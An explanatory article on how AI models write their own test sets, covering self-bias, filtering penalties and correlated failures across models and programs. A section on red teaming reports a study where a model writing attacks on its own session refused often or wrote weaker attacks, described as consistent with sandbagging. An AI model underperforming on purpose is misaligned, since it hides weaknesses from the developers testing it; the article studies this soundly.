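
The finished problem contains all three facts but only the last question. A model taking the test has to work out how many pens Jack and Jill have, whereas the generator already had each earlier answer when it wrote the next step. After each addition, two models from other families answer the new question. If either disagrees with the generator's answer, the program discards the addition and tries again. Finished problems have two to eight steps.

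Patel and colleagues built two other test sets on the same principle. For questions about documents, the generator first writes a question and its answer, then spreads the answer over several long documents full of similar but irrelevant material. For programming, it writes a function that calls several smaller functions, which are then hidden among a hundred unrelated ones.

GPT-4o-mini solved only 48.4% of the mathematics problems it wrote, and GPT-4o correctly answered only 55.3% of its own document questions. The mathematics score was low partly because the researchers had removed about three quarters of the problems that GPT-4o-mini could solve. Before that step, it probably solved between 80% and 90% of the problems, based on their figures.

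Construction still made a difference. For comparison, the researchers prompted a model directly for harder mathematics problems and filtered them in the same proportion. Three leading models solved 83 to 89% of those problems, compared with 60 to 65% of the constructed ones. A manual check found errors in 34 of the 100 directly written problems. The constructed sets probably contain some errors too, since nobody checked every item by hand.

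CHASE can expose a weakness that the generator doesn't recognise, provided the weakness lies in combining steps. A fault in a single step would not produce a valid test item. If the generator got "three times 4" wrong, the checking models would normally disagree and the program would discard the step. If they made the same mistake, the wrong answer would enter the answer key. People also chose to make the problems hard through long chains of steps in one case and long documents in another. Exposing another kind of weakness would need another procedure, and Patel and colleagues say that designing one takes repeated trial and error.

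### When the author refuses or writes weak tests

A model may be able to write an input that it fails and still not do so. This is most likely in red teaming, where testers try to make a model do something harmful, because developers train models to refuse such requests. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, measured how much it matters whether the session under attack also writes the attacks. After an attack fails, the model under test explains why, and either the same session or a separate session of the same model writes the next attempt. A program checks the simulated environment to see whether the attack achieved its goal, so the result doesn't depend on a grader's opinion.

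Attacks succeeded in 46.2% of tasks when the session under test wrote them and in 63.2% when a separate session did. Refusals occurred in 47.8% of tasks in the first case and 13.9% in the second. Both sessions used the same weights, so the gap comes from role and context. Several features of the context changed at once, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered most. The separate session was not continuing a conversation in which it had been serving a user, and it had a history of earlier attempts to work from.

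Refusals account for only part of the gap. With one software framework, GPT-5.1 refused in 84% of tasks when it had to write attacks on its own session. With another it refused in only 3.6%, but it wrote weaker attacks, and the success rate for attacks submitted directly to the model fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), but they make no claim about intent. In a smaller study with GPT-5.5, the gap between the two arrangements was 2.4 to 10.6 percentage points.

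Weak attempts are a bigger problem for a test builder than refusals, which are easy to count. A developer using the second framework would have found that the same model resisted 39% of the attacks when the session under test wrote them, but 14.5% when a separate session did. A test set of weak attempts would also look much like one from an author with a blind spot, because both contain valid items that the model passes.

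A developer can partly separate the two explanations by giving the same model the writing task again in a new session with a different role. If the model now writes inputs that it fails, inability doesn't explain why it wrote none before. If it still writes none, both explanations remain possible. Items the model refuses to write should count as missing from the test set, never as passes. Some developers use a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse, as the author. Anthropic did so in its audit of Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI did in some of its GPT-Red experiments. This addresses refusals, but the GPT-5.1 result shows that a model that hardly ever refuses can still write weak attacks.

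The session under test was still useful for explaining failed attacks. Attacks written by a separate session succeeded 63.2% of the time when the session under test explained the failures and 57.3% when another session did. Removing the model's reasoning from the record used for the explanation lowered later success by 6 to 17 points. As in Kim and Moon's study of images, the useful information about a model's weaknesses became available only after the model had attempted the task.

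## How a test set favours or penalises the model that wrote it

When a model writes test inputs, the developer's choice of which to keep can bias that model's score in either direction. The model tends to score too well compared with other models if the developer keeps every valid input, but it scores too badly if the developer keeps only the inputs it failed.

Suppose the shop has to choose between its model, M, and a rival, N. N handles leap years correctly but gets one in five of the other hard date questions wrong. A calendar program marks every answer.

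| Test set | M's score | N's score |
|---|---|---|
| The staff's 100 questions, ten of which run across 29 February | 90% | 82% |
| M's own 100 questions, none of which do | 100% | 80% |
| The ten staff questions that M failed | 0% | 100% |

M leads by 8 points on the staff's questions and by 20 on the questions it wrote, but it trails on the third set. The questions in all three sets are valid and their reference answers are correct, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would not find either bias.

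### Self-bias measured by rank

Xu and colleagues measured self-bias, the advantage a model has on a test set it wrote, in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language direction, and all three models translated them. The prompts varied the topic, length and style to keep the texts diverse. In one arrangement, MetricX-QE, a scoring program unrelated to the three models, rated the translations. In another, the model that had written the texts also rated the translations. The researchers turned the ratings for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. They defined self-bias as

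self-bias = a model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

A negative value means the model ranks itself better than the other models rank it. These are the results when each model wrote and graded its own test, averaged over translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo.

| Translator | Rank on Gemini's test | Rank on GPT-4.1's test | Rank on Claude's test | Self-bias |
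|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Each model comes first on its own test, so a developer who used only one of the three tests would pick the model that wrote it. Claude, for example, has an average rank of 1.123 on its own test and 1.673 on the other two.

When MetricX-QE did the rating, self-bias shrank to −0.124 for Gemini, −0.239 for GPT-4.1 and −0.093 for Claude. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage remained when it only wrote the texts, but most of Claude's disappeared. Xu and colleagues state that a model can change the rankings by writing the test, even if it doesn't grade the answers. The rankings in the table don't establish that, because they come from models that both wrote and graded the test.

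Xu and colleagues also say that the two biases compound. When the models graded translations of human-written texts, self-bias was −0.302 for Gemini, −0.443 for GPT-4.1 and −0.303 for Claude. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, that is more than when they also wrote the texts. The researchers warn that the figures aren't directly comparable, because the texts differ. It is safer to conclude that a model that writes the test gains a further advantage by grading it.

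### Where the advantage comes from

Part of the explanation may be that models avoid writing texts they can't translate well. When a model had to supply a translation along with each text, it wrote texts that were easier to translate. For Bemba, Gemini's error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73, while Claude's fell only from 4.07 to 3.89. Such texts may be easier for every translator, so these scores alone don't show that the model that wrote them gains an advantage over other models. But asking a model for a question and its answer in one step is likely to produce easier questions.

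Self-bias persisted when the models wrote only the texts, and Xu and colleagues attribute this remaining bias to repetitive writing. Each model's texts resembled one another, even on different topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating the same words, as did 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Gemini handled its own texts of this kind slightly better than the other two models did, though few real users would send such inputs. When it translated the ones in Aymara, 90% of its translations still contained the repetition, compared with 94% for each of the other models.

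To test this explanation, the researchers picked out the 50 most repetitive and the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts. With MetricX-QE rating the translations, self-bias was smaller on the varied texts for all three models:

| Author model | 50 most repetitive texts | 50 most varied texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.240 | −0.170 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.296 | −0.195 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.205 | 0.045 |

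Choosing varied inputs is therefore an easy partial remedy, since the model only has to write about four times as many drafts as the test needs. It does much less to reduce bias from grading. When the models also graded, GPT-4.1's self-bias only went from −0.280 to −0.265, and Claude's from −0.685 to −0.600.

The researchers used languages with little written data because the models differ more on them. On Chinese-to-English translation, average ratings were between 5.5 and 6 on a six-point scale, which left little room for a bias to appear.

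The choice of languages probably makes self-bias look larger than it is in common languages. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. Two of the models also showed less self-bias in English than in Bemba when they wrote open-ended questions for chatbots. Gemini's was −0.018 in English and −0.385 in Bemba, and Claude's was 0.005 and −0.180. Xu and colleagues describe self-bias in English and Korean as near zero, but GPT-4.1's was −0.205 in English, −0.208 in Korean and −0.218 in Bemba, so writing a test in English doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

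### What peer rankings cannot establish

This measure uses the other models' rankings as a proxy for true quality. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that those models may be biased themselves. An unbiased model can therefore appear self-biased because its peers are. Suppose models A, B and C are equally good, so that each has an average rank of 2 on a fair test. A and B always rank themselves first and rank the other two fairly, while C has no bias. C gives itself an average rank of 2, but A and B give it 2.5 because they always put themselves first. The formula then assigns C a self-bias of −0.5.

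A related problem arises with graders. *Play Favorites* (2025), a statistical study of models that grade their own outputs, points out that a grader may score its own outputs higher because they really are better. Without an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings, a researcher could mistake an accurate grader for a biased one. In the study by Xu and colleagues, MetricX-QE provides an outside rating of the translations but doesn't show which test set selects texts most fairly.

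For robustness claims, a bigger limitation is that ranks can't reveal a weakness all the models share. If all three mistranslate the same Bemba construction equally badly, the error doesn't change their ranks, regardless of the test's author.

The models agreed more when they tested much weaker models. All three ranked the open models Gemma3-27B, Mistral-Large and Qwen3-32B in the same order. The average ranks were also similar, except that GPT-4.1 placed Qwen3-32B somewhat lower than the others did. A developer can therefore rely more on a test written by a strong model to compare weak models than to compare that model with its closest competitors.

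### Self-bias measured against human-written tests

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, used human-written tests as the baseline and measured accuracy instead of rank. Because some tests are harder than others, they first calculated a relative performance:

relative performance = the model's accuracy ÷ the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test

Self-bias is the model's relative performance on its own test minus its relative performance on a human-written one. A positive value means that the model's own test favours it, whereas a positive value in the rank measure means that the test penalises it. In the shop's case, with N as the only reference model, M's relative performance is 90/82, or 1.10, on the staff's questions and 100/80, or 1.25, on its own questions, so its self-bias is 0.15.

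Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding. Yuan and colleagues compared the results with the established benchmarks MATH and MMLU-Pro. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about six percentage points. All seven models are now old, and newer ones may have more or less self-bias.

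A model's self-bias can be zero even when its test set has gaps. Suppose N also has M's leap-year fault, so it scores 72% on the staff's questions and still scores 80% on M's. M's relative performance is then 1.25 on both sets and its self-bias is zero, although its own questions still don't reveal the failures on leap years. Self-bias measures whether the model that wrote the test gains an advantage over the reference models, so it can't detect a blind spot that all the models share.

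The human-written baseline can also be unreliable, because some models may have seen its questions in training. Yuan and colleagues found statistical signs of this in models that did worse on nearly all the model-written tests than their scores on the human-written ones would suggest. In language understanding, four of the seven models showed these signs. Leaked questions raise a model's score on the human-written test, which makes its self-bias look smaller and the other models' self-bias look larger.

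Even without a leak, a human-written test may cover different topics from a model-written one. The 2022 datasets by Perez, Ringer and colleagues contain human-written and model-written questions in the same categories of AI risk. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions about power and to 88% of the model-written ones. Across all 16 categories, the gap between its answers to the two groups averaged 23 percentage points, and the gap for GPT-3.5 averaged 14. The gap shrank to 2 or 3 points when newer models wrote the questions from prompts based on the human writers' topics, so the choice of topics was probably part of the cause. The human-written questions also contained errors, and a grading model rated them slightly lower than the model-written ones, so the difference alone doesn't show which set was at fault.

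### Wrong answers, question choice and style

Yuan and colleagues also measured three possible causes of self-bias separately. To test style, they had the model reword human-written questions. To test question choice, they had the model write the questions and another source reword and answer them. To test the effect of wrong answers in the answer key, they used human-written questions and had the model supply the key.

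| Cause | Mathematics | Share of the three | Language understanding | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers | 0.092 | 67% | 0.055 | 80% |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
| Language style | 0.021 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |

The shares are percentages of the sum of the three effects. That sum is larger than the measured self-bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics), so the effects evidently overlap, and the shares are only a rough guide to what a developer would gain by removing one cause.

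Wrong reference answers may matter most because they change both models' scores. If M supplied the answer key for the staff's 100 questions, its own score would rise from 90% to 100%, and N's would fall from 82% to 72%, because the program would mark N wrong on all ten leap-year questions. M's self-bias would be 0.29, about twice as much as when it writes the questions. The researchers also prove that, averaged over all the models, a model agrees with its own answer key at least as often as with keys from the whole group, whichever answers are right. A single model can still agree more often with another model's key than with its own.

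To measure the effect of question choice, Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to reword and answer the questions because human annotators would have been too expensive. If o3-mini makes the same mistakes as some of the seven models being evaluated, the estimate of how much each cause contributes will be wrong. This is more of a concern because two of those models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also came from OpenAI.

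A small effect of question choice is weak evidence against blind spots. In this study, the figure measures whether the questions suit the model that wrote them better than they suit the reference models. If the test set omits a class of inputs that all the models fail, the omission would not increase the figure.

### Pooling tests from several authors

The *SILENCER* method reduces self-bias by using several models to write the test set. The models share a list of topics, and one of them, chosen at random, rewords each question. Each model then reviews the answers that the others gave to its questions and may correct its own answer key. Finally, the method pools the questions, taking more from some models than from others.

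To set the proportions, the program starts with equal shares and calculates how well each model does on the pool. It then measures how closely the results on each author's test correlate with those on the pool. Authors whose tests correlate more closely get a larger share, and the program repeats the calculation until the shares settle.

On average, across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' results on the generated tests and on human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Yuan and colleagues estimate that these improvements required the models to process about 30% more text.

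Most of the gain came from simply pooling the questions, as the mathematics results with one of the generation methods illustrate.

| Stage | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| One author, no correction | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Shared topics, rewording and corrected answers | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| The same, pooled in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| The same, pooled in adjusted shares | 0.014 | 0.939 |

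With only three models writing questions, adjusting each model's share of the questions made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.912 instead of 0.909). A developer with a few models available could therefore take equal numbers of questions from each.

Adjusting the shares could even harm a robustness test. If one author's questions expose a weakness that the other authors' questions miss, its results will agree less with the pool, and the method will give it a smaller share. A smaller share makes sense if the disagreement comes from bias or bad questions, but here it would remove the most valuable part of the test. The method is therefore better suited to comparing models than to finding their weaknesses.

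### Why more tests from the same author add little

Ma and colleagues found a similar problem in tests for computer programs. They had three open models write 50 tests each, with expected outputs, for problems from programming competitions. Each problem came with wrong programs that people had submitted, about 37 on average. The model-written tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs, and they caught every wrong program on fewer than 10% of the problems.

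The models' programs easily passed the tests the models had written. On problems with published official tests, they did substantially better on their own tests than on the official ones. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign of blind spots. They also found that mistakes in model-written programs resemble one another much more than people's mistakes do, so tests aimed at typical model mistakes will miss many human ones.

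Weak tests would give the same result even if the models had no blind spots, since almost any program passes a weak test. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run each model's programs on the other models' tests and check whether programs do unusually well on tests written by the same model.

Adding more tests doesn't fully make up for their similarity. Ma and colleagues give an approximate ceiling on the chance that any number of tests will detect a fault:

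ceiling = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

Here p is the average chance that one test detects the fault, and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between tests, which measures how much they tend to detect or miss the fault together. The formula is based on a rule from survey statistics that n correlated tests are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that approaches 1/ρ as n grows. The table uses p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1.

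| Number of tests | Equivalent number of independent tests | Chance of detection | Chance if the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 24% | 40% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 38% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 40% | Almost 100% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 40% | 100% |

Ma and colleagues call the ceiling an approximate upper bound, but the true limit depends on why the tests are correlated. Suppose two authors both have p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1. The first has a 66% chance of sharing the blind spot, in which case none of its tests will ever detect the fault. If it doesn't share the blind spot, each test has a 14.5% chance of detecting the fault. The second author always has some chance of detecting it, with an 84% probability that the chance is 2% per test and a 16% probability that it is 21%. After 100 tests, the first author has a 34% chance of having found the fault, and more tests won't raise it. The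 second has an 89% chance, which keeps rising towards 100% with more tests. A developer who knows only p and ρ can't tell which case applies.

In the experiments, detection did level off. On problems from the AtCoder website, 100 randomly generated inputs per problem caught 83% of the wrong programs. The researchers' method, SAGA, caught 94% with 50 inputs. SAGA gives the model correct human-written programs, wrong submissions and their corrected versions, and asks it to write tests based on what it finds in them.

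On a smaller set of 270 recent problems, SAGA's tests caught every known wrong program on 33% of the problems, compared with 17% for random inputs. SAGA learned from wrong submissions to the same problems the researchers scored it on, which may have improved its results. A version that used only correct programs still reached 26%, so human work helped even without examples of mistakes.

### The penalty from keeping only failures

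A developer who wants a difficult test set may discard every input that a chosen model, A, handles correctly. A then scores zero by construction, and another model, B, gets a score that depends only on how many of A's failures it shares. Suppose each model fails 10% of all inputs. B scores 90% on the filtered set if the two models' failures are independent, and 50% if it shares half of A's failures. In both cases B looks far better than A, although they are equally accurate on the unfiltered inputs.

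Model A might score above zero when it is rerun on the filtered test, because its output varies between runs, but that would not show that it had improved. The penalty is also smaller when the filter removes only some of the inputs that the model handled correctly, as with the CHASE mathematics problems.

Phang and colleagues measured this penalty in their 2021 study of filtered test sets. They trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each item, and removed the items that most of those classifiers got right. They then compared each model's rank on the full test set with its rank on the set filtered using the same base model. Every model dropped several places except the weakest, which had little or no room to fall. None rose, although random noise would have moved some of them up.

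Comparisons between models were still very noisy. On one of the four test sets, most models had scored between 80 and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. With scores so close together, a few items can change the ranking.

The same pattern appeared when people wrote inputs to fool a particular model. In the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, that model was RoBERTa-Large. It scored markedly below chance on the resulting items, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because only two of the models they tested had been targeted in this way.

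Later work doesn't settle whether filtering penalises the model that does it. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes a way to remove easy items from established benchmarks. Removing them changed some models' rankings, but the paper doesn't test for this penalty. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, checks for filtering bias, but only for an advantage to the filtering models. The researchers attribute the higher scores of some filtering families to the strength of the Claude and GPT models. If they are right, that strength could also have hidden a penalty.

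Filtering also raises the share of items with doubtful answers. Phang and colleagues found that human annotators agreed less on the items left after filtering, and that stronger filtering models left more of these items. Some may be difficult or ambiguous, and others may have the wrong reference answer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have a wrong reference answer, and a model is right 95% of the time. It will fail about 49 of the other 980 items, and it will also be marked wrong on about 19 of the 20 because its correct answers don't match the reference. If the developer keeps only the items marked wrong, the share with a wrong reference answer rises from 2% to about 28%.

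A filtered set is still useful as a collection of known faults if someone checks the answers. To compare models, a developer could filter with several models and combine the results, which Phang and colleagues suggest might reduce the penalty on any one of them. This would cost more and wouldn't remove the doubtful items. They also advise against using the filtering model to measure how hard the set is. To report how often that model fails, the developer needs to know how many inputs there were before filtering. If M fails 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen dates, its failure rate on such dates is about 2%, but its failure rate on the 20 left after filtering is 100%.

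## Choosing a test author that fails differently

The obvious remedy for a test set that M wrote is to have someone else write it. The shop could ask its rival's model N, a model from a third company, or its own staff. Software engineers learned long ago that people easily overestimate how much a second author's mistakes will differ from the first's.

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions on every input and uses the majority output. This protects against a fault in one version, but not against the problem of coincident failures, in which several versions fail on the same input.

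### Why separate teams still fail together

If two programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 1 input in 10,000. Engineers hoped that programs written by teams with no contact would come close to this rate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that such programs usually fail together more often because some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

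Let θ(x) be the chance that a version by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs across inputs. The first term is the value we would get if failures were independent. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

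| How the failures are spread | One version fails | Both versions fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.01 on every input | 0.01 | 0.0001 | The same |
| θ = 0.1 on a tenth of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 times as often |
| θ = 1 on a hundredth of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 times as often |

In the second row, if the first version fails on an input, that input must be in the hard tenth, so the second version has a 10% chance of failing on it, not 1%. The failures are correlated because both teams found the same inputs difficult, not because they copied from each other or made the same slip.

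In the third row, every version has the same blind spot, so a second version adds nothing because it fails exactly where the first one does. Two copies of one language model come close to this case if the model always gives the same wrong answer, as M does with leap years.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the result to teams that use different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function:

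P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for methods A and B, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose each method has θ = 0.1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 elsewhere. If the two hard tenths are identical, both versions fail on 0.001 of inputs, as before. If the overlap is 1% of all inputs, both fail on 0.0001, the same as for independent failures. If the tenths don't overlap, the two versions never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent.

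A negative covariance is possible but not a safe assumption. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls it unlikely in practice and adds that the Eckhardt–Lee result is then the worst case. Changing the method may gain little, but it does no harm if the methods are equally good.

### What changes when the second party writes tests

A test author looks for faults in an existing program rather than writing a second version of it. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues adapted the two formulas to this case in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000) by averaging over faults instead of inputs. θ_A(i) is now the chance that one application of method A misses fault i. A second application of the same method tends to miss what the first one missed, so the share of faults left after both is E[θ_A²], which is larger than E[θ_A]²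 unless all faults are equally hard to find.

They illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling. Psychologists had put eight known faults into each of two programs and asked computer science students to find them. The analysis covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested the programs. Some faults were hard for one group and easy for the other, such as one that 94% of the testers missed but only 15% of the code readers did. From these rates, the researchers calculated what share of the faults two rounds of work would miss.

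| Two rounds of work | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading twice | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| One of each, if misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

On both programs, one round of each method did better than two rounds of code reading, although code reading was the better method on its own. On the first program, a slightly positive covariance didn't cancel the benefit. On the second, combining the methods did better than it would have if their failures were independent.

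The mixture is always better if two rounds of A would leave as much undetected as two rounds of B. The proof takes one line. The average of a square is positive unless the two methods are identical, so

E[(θ_A − θ_B)²] = E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²] − 2E[θ_A θ_B] > 0

and E[θ_A θ_B], the share that the mixture misses, must be smaller than the share that either method misses alone in two rounds. If one method is much stronger than the other, this guarantee disappears. With several methods of similar strength, the best plan is to divide the work as evenly as possible, so five rounds with three methods should go two, two and one.

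Three things are different when the methods are language models that write tests.

A weak test author does less damage than a weak program version in a vote, where two bad programs can outvote a good one. Useless test inputs cost money and dilute the score, but they don't cancel a verified failure.

A test misses a model's faults when its author leaves out the questions that would expose them, which can happen even if the author doesn't share those faults. N answers leap-year questions correctly but may never write any, while a model that gets them wrong but treats them as hard may write many. Researchers mostly measure wrong answers, because they are easier to count than omissions, so their figures are only indirect evidence about test authors.

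The railway calculation also treats the chance of missing a fault as a fixed property of the method. That assumption fails when M writes its own test, because the training that gave M its fault probably also shaped which cases it treats as difficult. Suppose M mishandles leap years. In this invented example, an author that handles leap years correctly includes them in 60% of its test sets, and an author with M's fault includes them in 5%. If M writes its own test, the fault goes unnoticed 95% of the time. An author with an even chance of sharing the fault misses it 67.5% of the time, and an author without the fault still misses it 40% of the time. Changing the author helps a good deal here, but a clean result from even the best of these authors would be weak evidence.

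### Knight and Leveson's experiment, repeated with coding agents

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without contacting one another. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, and the researchers then ran all the versions on a million more. Two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

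The size of the effect depends on how people work. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 experiment in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner procedure drastically reduced coincident failures.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with language models in place of the students. The study used 69 combinations of five coding tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), 23 models and three programming languages. Each combination produced one program from the original specification, and 48 programs passed the 200 test cases. On the next million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times.

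At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent. The excess was greater within each language. The 13 Pascal programs had 419 coincident failures, compared with about 3 expected, and the Python group and the Rust group also had 419 each.

Using different tools made identical failures slightly less common. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of same-tool pairs (34 of 52) and 55% of different-tool pairs (87 of 158).

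Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted an input as a failure if at least two of the three got it wrong. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

The strong correlation and the large benefit come from different faults, so they don't contradict each other. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing one fault that affects the same 419 inputs. If so, the averages divide as follows.

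| Source of failures per million inputs | Single program | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| The fault that 18 programs share | 157 | 131 |
| All other faults | 230 | Less than 0.1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removes almost all the failures unique to one program, most of which came from the one very poor program. It removes only a sixth of the failures from the shared fault, because 37.5% of single programs have that fault and, in 31% of randomly chosen groups of three, at least two programs have it. If 30 of the 48 programs had shared the fault, voting would have increased these failures, because the fault would have been in 62.5% of single programs but in the majority of programs in 69% of groups. Almost all the failures that remain after voting are shared, so a developer who looked only at the fall in average failures would wrongly conclude that the programs complement one another well.

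The shared fault was a mistake in geometry. Part of the specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the triangle has an obtuse angle, a smaller circle contains them. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems right for a smaller group of failures caused by an ambiguity about angles, but the circle error looks more like an ordinary mistake that many models make.

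The source of the test inputs matters as much as the result. A model with this misconception is unlikely to write a test with an obtuse triangle, because it doesn't treat obtuse triangles as a special case. The random generator produced such cases because the misconception didn't influence its choice of inputs. It needed many inputs to expose the fault, since a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has only an 8% chance of showing up in the 200 cases of the first screening.

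The experiment covers one specification and one program per combination, so it provides little evidence of how much the figures would vary in a second run.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Larger studies have counted shared errors directly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used many models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly.

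| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement if both chose at random among wrong options | 33% | 13% |
| Added by a shared developer | 2 points | 7 points |
| Added by a shared base architecture | Not measured | 8 points |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13 points | 5 points |

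On Helm, the accuracy of two models mattered more to how often they shared errors than whether they came from the same company. A developer who picks a test author from another company can therefore expect a modest reduction in shared errors.

Models from different companies can also be very similar. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

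The comparison with random choice makes the overlap look worse than it is, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others and two unrelated people would also fall for the same ones. Errors in the answer key may also explain part of the link with accuracy. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same mistake, and such cases make up a large share of the apparent errors of very accurate models. Suppose that the key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions and that the two models' errors are independent. Among the questions on which both are marked wrong, the models will agree on about 40% if each is right 70% of the time, and on 89% if each is right 95% of the time.

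Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), corrects for the fact that two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

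The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. With independent errors, they would agree on about 81.3% of questions (81% where both are right and 0.3% where both pick the same wrong option). If half of each model's errors are the same wrong answers to the same questions, they agree on 90%, and CAPA is 0.46. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to all the options, so it also detects when two models lean towards the same wrong answer without choosing it.

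The same pattern appears in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites as typical of human forecasters. These models are old, and the correlation doesn't measure only shared misconceptions. Two forecasters who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be wrong by the same amount in the same direction on every event.

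### Shared failures in generated programs

Programs show more clearly than multiple-choice questions whether models fail in the same way, because a program can be run on many inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 competition problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. GPT-5-mini, which was not one of the twelve, generated the test inputs, and the expected outputs came from human-written solutions. A test builder could separate the roles in the same way.

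Of the programs that passed three basic tests, 88% passed all the others. Voting among three programs raised this to 90%, and voting among five raised it to 91%. For comparison, the researchers calculated how much voting would have helped if the programs had failed independently.

| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain, three programs | Share of the possible gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
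| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All with one style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| With at least two styles of prompt | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models was much more effective than mixing prompts, so a developer who asks M for tests in three different ways is still likely to get tests with M's weaknesses. Going from three programs to five didn't help, because the extra programs mostly failed on the same inputs.

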